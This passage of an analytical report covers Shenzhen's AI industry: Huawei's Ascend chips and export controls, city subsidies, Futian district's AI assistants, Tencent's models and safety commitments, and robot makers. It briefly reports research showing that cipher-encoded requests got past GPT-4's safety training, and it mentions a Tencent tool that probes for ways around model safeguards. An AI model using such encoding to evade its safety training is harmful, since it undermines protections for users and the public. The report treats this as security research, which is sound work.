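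*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a far larger model, with 718 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The engineers simulated different designs before choosing one. Ascend chips calculate quickly relative to how fast they move data, so wide layers, which do more calculation for each transfer, performed best in the simulations. Huawei rated the model as comparable to DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

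Training reached 30% of the chips' peak speed. This share, called model FLOPs utilization, is the number of calculations the model strictly requires divided by the number the chips could theoretically do in the same time. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters and no experts, exceeded 50% on 8,192 chips. The 35% gain reported for Pangu Pro MoE is relative, like a rise from 20% to 27%.

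A chip that reaches a high share of its peak speed isn't necessarily fast. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a share of only 21% for the main training of a model on Nvidia's B300, but the B300's peak is 2,250 teraflops at 16 bits, so it still delivers about 470 teraflops, almost twice the theoretical peak of the original Ascend 910.

With CloudMatrix384, Huawei tries to make up for slower chips with better connections. The system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors so that any of them can exchange data directly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* tested it running DeepSeek-R1, not training a model. Separate groups of chips process prompts, generate answers and store earlier results. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 answer tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between the tokens of an answer.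 When the engineers cut that delay to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip, so a very responsive service needs several times as many chips to produce the same output.

Other developers' use of Ascend is perhaps better evidence than Huawei's own papers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the parameters in DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Ascend system. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) presents a model for understanding and generating images that runs entirely on Ascend, from training to public use. Its developers had to replace some components written for Nvidia-style chips and found that memory per chip was the limiting factor in training.

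In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how the spread of values in the attention layers changes from layer to layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building on another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend chips, with its own architecture, and that some code came from open-source projects whose licences it had followed. The correlation is a reason to investigate, but models with similar designs may also show similar patterns. Training logs and early versions of the model would be much better evidence for either side.

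### Other institutes and safety research

Shenzhen's other institutes also contribute research and trained researchers. IDEA, an institute for the digital economy, developed Grounding DINO (2023), which finds objects in a picture from a written description. Researchers at SIAT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes in Shenzhen, helped create ESRGAN (2018), a widely used method for sharpening low-resolution images. According to 鹏城实验室 (2021), SUSTech, a local university, offered 30 doctoral places jointly with Pengcheng Laboratory in 2021, with students taking courses at the university and doing research on the laboratory's national projects. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen) agreed to set up a joint laboratory with Huawei to improve wireless networks, according to SRIBD's *Future Network Optimization Innovation Laboratory*.

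*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), a safety paper by researchers at CUHK-Shenzhen and colleagues at Tencent, showed that people could get round GPT-4's safety training by writing their requests in a cipher. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language but did not reliably refuse them in encoded text. Pengcheng Laboratory's known work is closer to security. Gao's 2020 talk covered secure data sharing, and the laboratory runs a simulated network for practising cyberattacks and defence. It has no known research on whether large models behave as intended.

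### The US measures since 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to export controlled goods to Huawei. This cut the company off from many American parts and design tools. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make chips that Huawei had designed, including the Ascend 910, because most of that work took place outside the United States.

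The department closed this gap in 2020. Under the new rule, a foreign factory that used American technology or equipment needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, and almost every advanced factory uses some. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, a month before Cloud Brain II began trial operation. Huawei still had its designs and a stock of chips, but it needed a new manufacturer.

That manufacturer was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which the department put on the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC also could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government did not license their export to China. SMIC can produce 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. But each pass adds cost and can introduce defects, so a production line makes fewer working chips.

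In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The equipment rules limit how quickly SMIC can expand and improve its production. The chip rules, which do not limit Huawei's manufacturing, helped the company find customers by removing Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market.

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Two South Korean companies and an American one make almost all of it. Without this memory, an Ascend processor is of little use for training large models. Huawei can draw on stocks or use Chinese memory, but its output now depends on a second scarce component.

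The US Department of Commerce put Pengcheng Laboratory on the Entity List in January 2025. Federal Register (2025) gives the reason as acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Suppliers now need a licence to sell the laboratory any item subject to US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. MERICS also mentions a belief that the Chinese military uses the laboratory's simulated network to practise attacks, though this is weaker evidence than a documented purchase. Cloud Brain III can still use Huawei's processors, but the laboratory will find it harder to buy American equipment and software.

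Later that month the department tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025). TSMC had filled another company's orders for large numbers of processors without knowing that they would end up in Ascend chips. Some of the Ascend chips in use since then therefore contain processors made by TSMC rather than by Chinese manufacturers.

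In May 2025 the department warned that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained or produced them in violation of those rules. This guidance affects production only indirectly, by making foreign customers wary and so leaving Huawei more dependent on sales in China.

The most important relaxation came in January 2026, when the department began to review exports to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of normally refusing them. It kept the controls on manufacturing equipment and memory and left Huawei on the Entity List. No later rule is known to have lifted these restrictions.

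### Ascend compared with Nvidia

Huawei says its Ascend 950 series reaches 1 petaflop in 8-bit calculation. The 950DT is the version with faster memory. Zhou and She (2026, *From chips to systems*) saw the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system with 1,024 of Huawei's new chips, at a trade fair in Shanghai in July. Nvidia's nearest equivalent is the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 B300-generation chips. The table uses the manufacturers' peak speeds for 8-bit calculation, and the totals for the two systems are partly calculated by multiplying the figures for single chips.

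| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 72 |
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 1 | About 4.5 | About 1,000 | About 320–360 |
| Fast memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | About 147 TB | About 21 TB |
| Memory speed per chip | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

A single Nvidia chip is more than four times as fast as one of Huawei's and has twice the memory. Huawei's system is about three times as fast as Nvidia's cabinet, but it needs 14 times as many chips.

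It also needs much more electricity, although the exact figure for the Atlas 950 is unclear. Huawei lists a "100 kW power supply", which presumably refers to one cabinet, because it would provide less than 100 watts per chip if it covered the whole system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the older CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's GB200 cabinet. The CloudMatrix384's peak performance is 300 petaflops at 16 bits, against 180 for Nvidia's, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per calculation. China can add power plants more easily than advanced chip factories, so this solution is workable, though expensive.

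### A limit on supply and a protected market

Supporters of the controls argue that they hold back both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips. The figures support the claim about quality. In 2020 Gao described the Ascend 910 as twice as fast as Nvidia's V100. The comparison favoured Huawei, since Nvidia had already released a faster successor, but the two companies were close. The Ascend 950 is now less than a quarter as fast as Nvidia's B300. Verdict reported that Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, explained the company's strategy of building large systems by citing the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland".

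Evidence on quantity is less direct. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* described plans to join 64 of them into one machine with 524,288 chips. Huawei's product page now lists a maximum of 1,024 chips per SuperPoD. The smaller system could reflect a shortage of chips or memory, or customers' preference for buying in smaller units. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that an executive at Moore Threads, a rival Chinese chipmaker, said in July 2026 that demand for computing power exceeded supply. Sellers have an interest in saying this, but it fits the other evidence.

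Critics reply that the controls gave Ascend a market it could not have won against Nvidia. Cloud Brain II received a top national science prize in July 2026. According to the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's report on the award, the project guided the construction of 25 computing centres. The newspaper also reports more than ten clusters of at least 10,000 Ascend chips each, and total shipments of over 1 million related Chinese chips. It gives no starting date for the shipments and does not define "related", so the total does not show how many chips Huawei makes in a year. Still, the clusters have required engineers outside Huawei to learn its software and fix its faults, and those engineers would keep that experience if the controls ended.

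Chinese regulators added to this protection from the US rules in 2025 by discouraging companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. The two arguments are compatible, because the controls gave Huawei customers while limiting what it could deliver. The limit on supply seems to matter more at present, since a protected market is worth less to a company that cannot fill its orders. That would change if SMIC and China's memory makers expanded enough to meet demand.

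## Tencent, the robot makers and the city as a user of AI

While Huawei was trying to make enough chips, the city government wanted more companies that would use them. In March 2025 its industry bureau issued an action plan to make Shenzhen an "AI pioneer city" by 2026. The main targets, which EyeShenzhen's *City reveals strategies to propel AI sector* (2025) also reported, were 3,000 AI companies and ten unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion). The plan also called for at least 100 new application scenarios a year and more than 80 exaflops (80,000 petaflops) of available AI computing.

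| | Target | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | More than 3,000 by 2026 | More than 2,600 larger ones (July 2026) |
| AI unicorns | More than 10 by 2026 | 5, or 13 with robot makers (January 2026) |
| AI computing | More than 80 exaflops by 2026 | 16.5 exaflops (end of 2025) |
| New scenarios | At least 100 a year | 100 (2025) |

The number of companies has apparently hardly changed. ABS News Service's *Shenzhen Unveils Aggressive Push to Lead in AI, Robotics* (2025) gave more than 2,600 when the plan came out. *深圳去年人工智能核心产业营收约2200亿元* (罗, 2026) reports that officials gave the same number in February 2026, but they counted only companies above the size threshold for official statistics, so the total may have grown. In September the city issued a new plan for 2026 to 2028. *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元* (王, 2026) reports that the target is again more than 3,000 AI companies, now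 by 2028. Either the city expects to miss the original date or it has adopted a stricter definition.

The new plan also aims to raise the core AI industry from about 220 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 300 billion in 2028. That requires growth of about 11% a year, roughly half the 20% in the earlier plan.

Whether Shenzhen has reached its target of ten AI unicorns depends on whether robot makers count. The 2026 list by the Hurun Research Institute, which ranks private companies, has 44 unicorns from Shenzhen, including eight in robotics and five in AI, according to the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily. If robot makers count, the city had already passed the target when it was set, as ABS News Service listed six AI unicorns and nine in robotics at the time.

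Computing capacity is the furthest behind its target. The mayor's work report of February 2026 put the city's capacity at 16.5 exaflops, and officials counted 54.3 exaflops including machines under construction. Cloud Brain III, which is in trial operation, has since added 10 exaflops. The target of 80 exaflops may include data centres outside the city, in Shaoguan and Gui'an, which the plan would connect to Shenzhen.

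### What the subsidies pay for

The city set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, 100 million for using them and 100 million for applying AI in important industries, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). With other programmes and district money, officials expected to raise 4.5 billion yuan for 2025 (环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025)).

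The largest item is the "training voucher", which pays part of the cost of renting computing power. Under the science and technology bureau's 2024 guide, it normally covered half of a contract, up to 3 million yuan a year for a small or medium-sized company. In 2025 the maximum rose to 60% of a contract and 10 million yuan. A small company that rented 10 million yuan of computing power could get back 3 million under the old terms and up to 6 million under the new ones.

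The industry bureau's subsidy rules, in force since 1 May 2026, cover the use of AI and the sale of robots:

- Model vouchers pay up to 30% of what a company spends on a large model from an unrelated provider, normally up to 1 million yuan a year. The model must be registered with the national internet regulator, which in practice means a Chinese one.
- Application projects receive 30% of the money invested, up to 2 million yuan for a demonstration and 10 million for a project that leads its industry.
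- Makers of humanoids, robot dogs and similar machines receive 5% of a product's annual sales, up to 3 million yuan, if the product sells at least 20 million yuan a year and they design or build it in Shenzhen.

Companies must spend at least 500,000 yuan on a model to qualify for a voucher, down from 1 million. A shop that spends 600,000 yuan on its chatbot can get back 180,000. The bureau pays all these subsidies after companies have spent the money, which protects public funds but is least helpful to companies that cannot pay up front.

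The 2026 rules make the results harder to judge, because the bureau dropped its minimum numbers of contracts and users for new AI products. Companies that developed such a product used to need at least five contracts or 100,000 users to qualify as a demonstration, and ten contracts or 1 million users for the larger grant. They must still show that the market has accepted their product. Dropping the minimums was odd after the legislature had criticized how the city followed up its scenarios.

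### Futian's digital employees

The city government is also a large user of AI. On 18 February 2025 Futian, the district where the city government has its offices, introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 administrative tasks, according to Shenzhen Government Online. They were software assistants built on DeepSeek-R1 and connected to the district's documents. They corrected official documents, answered questions about public services, and helped manage emergencies and attract investment. Earlier that month, Longgang district had connected the same model to its systems for more than 20,000 civil servants.

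Futian reported that the assistants formatted documents correctly more than 95% of the time and cut review time by 90%. The Global Times noted that the accuracy figure came from the district's own WeChat account, and no outside test of it is known. The claim is also modest, because a correctly formatted document can still contain factual errors. The district also advertised an "error rate below 5%", which may be the same result restated.

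Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian district's digital services bureau, told China Daily that the tools only assist with decisions and do not replace staff. The district assigns a human "guardian" to check the tools' output. A named official is a better safeguard than a general promise of oversight. But it's unclear what happens to a guardian who misses an error, or how a resident can find out that software caused one.

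In March 2026 the district introduced a second version based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out a series of steps on a computer. The contractor, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, had published the core code in January, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). The newspaper credits the new version with "autonomous decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with Gao's assurance. An agent may take several actions before anyone sees the result, so a guardian may not be able to check them beforehand, as is possible with a draft.

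By June Futian had 43 types of digital employee. This is probably not a reduction from the earlier 70, which seems to count individual assistants rather than types. 宋, 林 and 党 (2026) report in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线* that a first draft of meeting minutes now takes ten minutes instead of two hours, and processing the data for a report on similar complaints takes a day instead of about two weeks. Residents' satisfaction with how the district handled their complaints rose from 48% to about 70%, but that covers the whole service, including changes unrelated to AI.

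Four employees used to sort more than 200 complaints a day by hand and send them to departments. The software now sorts 89% of them with an accuracy of 82%, according to 刘 (2026), in *民生类案调研一天办结 福田区43类AI数智员工赋能政务提质增效*. If the 82% refers to the complaints it sorts, then out of 200 it sends about 146 to the right department and 32 to the wrong one, and leaves 22 to staff. The software also works at night and at weekends, so this may still be an improvement, but someone has to find the 32 misdirected complaints. The district has not published the four employees' accuracy, which is the most important figure to compare with the software's.

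Other offices plan to use AI in decisions with more at stake. *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现* (樊, 2026) describes a list of 15 planned government uses, including tools for assessing teachers for professional titles, handling work injury cases and checking claims to a trade union's mutual aid fund. The traffic police want to rate the accident risk of individual electric bicycle riders. Someone could lose a promotion or a payment because of a mistake in any of these systems, and the city still has no public procedure for grading such systems by risk.

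### Tencent's models and its safety commitments

Tencent develops its own large models under the name Hunyuan. Hunyuan-Large, which it released for download in November 2024, has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion for each token. In Tencent's tests it scored 88.4% on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, against 85.2% for the largest Llama 3.1 model from the American company Meta. Hunyuan-Large's licence lets companies use and modify the model but does not cover the European Union. Hunyuan 2.0 followed in December 2025, and Tencent offered it through its cloud service. It has 406 billion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token.

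The Shenzhen Special Zone Daily reported that by July 2026 the latest Hunyuan model was near the top of the usage ranking on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The ranking measures only how much developers use a model through OpenRouter, so a low price can raise a model's position as much as good answers can.

Tencent uses DeepSeek's models as well as its own Hunyuan models in its products. In February 2025 it began testing DeepSeek-R1 in WeChat's search function, and its assistant Yuanbao, which people can add to WeChat as a contact, offers both companies' models. WeChat has more than a billion users, so Tencent can offer them a new model without first having to win customers for it. Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) reported that in March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters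 for its engineers to help them install OpenClaw.

Tencent told investors in November 2025 that its capital expenditure for the year would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited, although it had enough for its own needs. When chips are scarce, it gives its own products priority over cloud customers. The Financial Times reported a month later that Tencent was using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Japan through a local data centre company. Renting chips abroad lets a Chinese company train on hardware it could not import, as long as US rules allow such rentals.

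Tencent set out its position on AI ethics before it built its large models. In 2018 its founder, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In 2019 the company made "tech for good" part of its official mission. These principles are too general for an outsider to check, since they include no test, for example, of whether a model is "controllable".

The commitments Tencent signed in December 2024 are more specific. It was one of 17 companies, including Huawei and DeepSeek, that signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The companies promised to manage risks throughout a model's development, to test models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), to protect data and to be more open about their systems. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking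 them. Tencent did not sign the international commitments that other developers, including China's Zhipu, made at the Seoul AI summit that May. Those require companies to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

Tencent's publications only partly match what it signed. Its researchers helped show that ciphers could defeat GPT-4's safety training, and one of its security teams offers a free tool, AI-Infra-Guard, that looks for weaknesses in AI software and tries to bypass models' safeguards. The company evidently knows how to run such tests, but its technical report on Hunyuan-Large gives detailed results for knowledge, mathematics and programming and none for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tencent may test for these privately, and Chinese providers must assess their models' content before registering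 them with the regulator, but outsiders can't tell from this how a Hunyuan model performed or what result would have delayed its release.

### UBTech and the younger robot makers

UBTech, founded in Shenzhen in 2012 and listed in Hong Kong since 2023, is among the first companies to sell humanoid robots to factories in quantity. Its main model, the Walker S2, is about as tall as an adult and can change its own battery. UBTech reported orders worth more than 1.3 billion yuan for its Walker humanoids in 2025 and built its thousandth Walker S2 that December. It expected to deliver about 500 that year. The contracts also cover software and services, so the price per robot is hard to work out from the orders.

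In factories the robots mostly move and stack boxes, sort parts and check quality. A UBTech executive told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at some of these tasks. At that rate, a robot working for 24 hours would do between 7 and 12 hours of human work, so it could replace one shift if it almost never stopped. Several of the largest orders came from centres that collect data for training robots, often with local government support, and not from factories. Those orders are weak evidence of whether a humanoid pays for itself on a production line.

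UBTech's main complaint is cost. One of its managers told a visiting team from Guangdong's provincial legislature that the company was confident about the technology, but that too few core parts were available locally and mass production costs were hard to reduce. The People's Daily, which reported the visit in October 2026, adds that parts suppliers have since moved into industrial parks and that robot makers buy less from other regions. It gives no figures for UBTech's costs before or after these changes.

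Shenzhen is known for its electronics suppliers, but a humanoid needs many parts that a phone does not, such as precision gears, strong compact motors and hands that can grip. The city's 2025 action plan listed motor drives and robotic arms and hands among the technologies that local companies still had to master.

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, is much bigger than any of the humanoid companies. Hurun valued it at 250 billion yuan in its 2026 global unicorn list, according to 吴 (2026) in *2026全球独角兽榜发布 深圳44家企业上榜*. Three robot companies founded in 2023 joined the list this year.

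| Company | Main products | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech | Humanoids for factories | Built its 1,000th Walker S2 in December 2025 |
| DJI | Drones and cameras | Established worldwide; valued at 250 billion yuan |
| AI² Robotics | Robots for industry and services | Pilot line for 1,000 robots; line for 10,000 planned for 2026 |
| X Square Robot | AI models for robots, home cleaning robot | Cleans homes alongside human cleaners |
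| EngineAI | Humanoids | Known for a front flip in 2025; no sales figure found |

The younger companies may not sell as many robots as they plan to be able to make. X Square's cleaning service is perhaps the harder technical test because every home is different, but a human cleaner still accompanies the robot.

Since February 2024 a special economic zone regulation has promoted the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. National rules require owners to register their drones and get permission to fly in controlled airspace, which generally includes everything above 120 metres. Cargo drones in the city had made more than 1 million flights by the end of 2025, according to the mayor's report. Futian flew 13,972 inspection missions that year, which led to 507 alerts.

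### City policy or the electronics supply chain

City officials credit their policies for this cluster of companies. Shenzhen has a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, which has invested in X Square, and it offers tailored help to a list of promising companies. The Shenzhen Special Zone Daily reports that 78% of the city's new unicorns in 2025 came from that list. But officials choose companies that already look likely to succeed, so many of them might have become unicorns without help.

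The other explanation is the electronics industry that grew up in Shenzhen over several decades. In a 15-kilometre strip known as Robot Valley, a company can finish a drawing, have the parts made and test the assembled robot on the same day. The maker of an AI voice recorder told the newspaper that it went from development to mass production in two months and 17 days. Large companies also spin off new ones. DJI's automotive unit became the separate company Zhuoyu in 2023, and the state carmaker FAW later invested more than 3.6 billion yuan in it.

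The timing suggests that the supply chain mattered more than the city's AI policies for the older companies. DJI and UBTech were both on Hurun's first list of Shenzhen unicorns in 2017, five years before the AI law and eight before the action plan. The two causes are harder to separate for the companies founded in 2023, which have had both subsidies and suppliers from the start. The founder of AI² Robotics credits both, along with investors. The causes also overlap, since the zone's early economic policies helped attract the electronics factories.

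Comparing Shenzhen with other cities could partly show whether policy or local suppliers better explain its robot makers' success. Shenzhen's Qianhai district pays AI companies 60 yuan per square metre per month towards their rent for three years, and CSET's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese localities often compete with such offers. Policy would be the better explanation if cities with similar subsidies but few electronics suppliers produced as many successful robot makers, while far fewer would suggest that suppliers matter more. Robot makers' purchasing records would also help, because UBTech's complaint suggests that the local supply chain is weaker for humanoids than for drones.

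A better test would compare companies that narrowly won a subsidy with those that narrowly missed it. A robot with annual sales of 21 million yuan qualifies for the city's reward and one with 19 million does not, although their makers are probably much alike. If the winners grew no faster over the next few years, the subsidy had little effect. The industry bureau should have the records for this comparison, since experts review the applications for this reward and for AI application projects. The bureau's rules also require it to commission outside evaluations of the subsidies.
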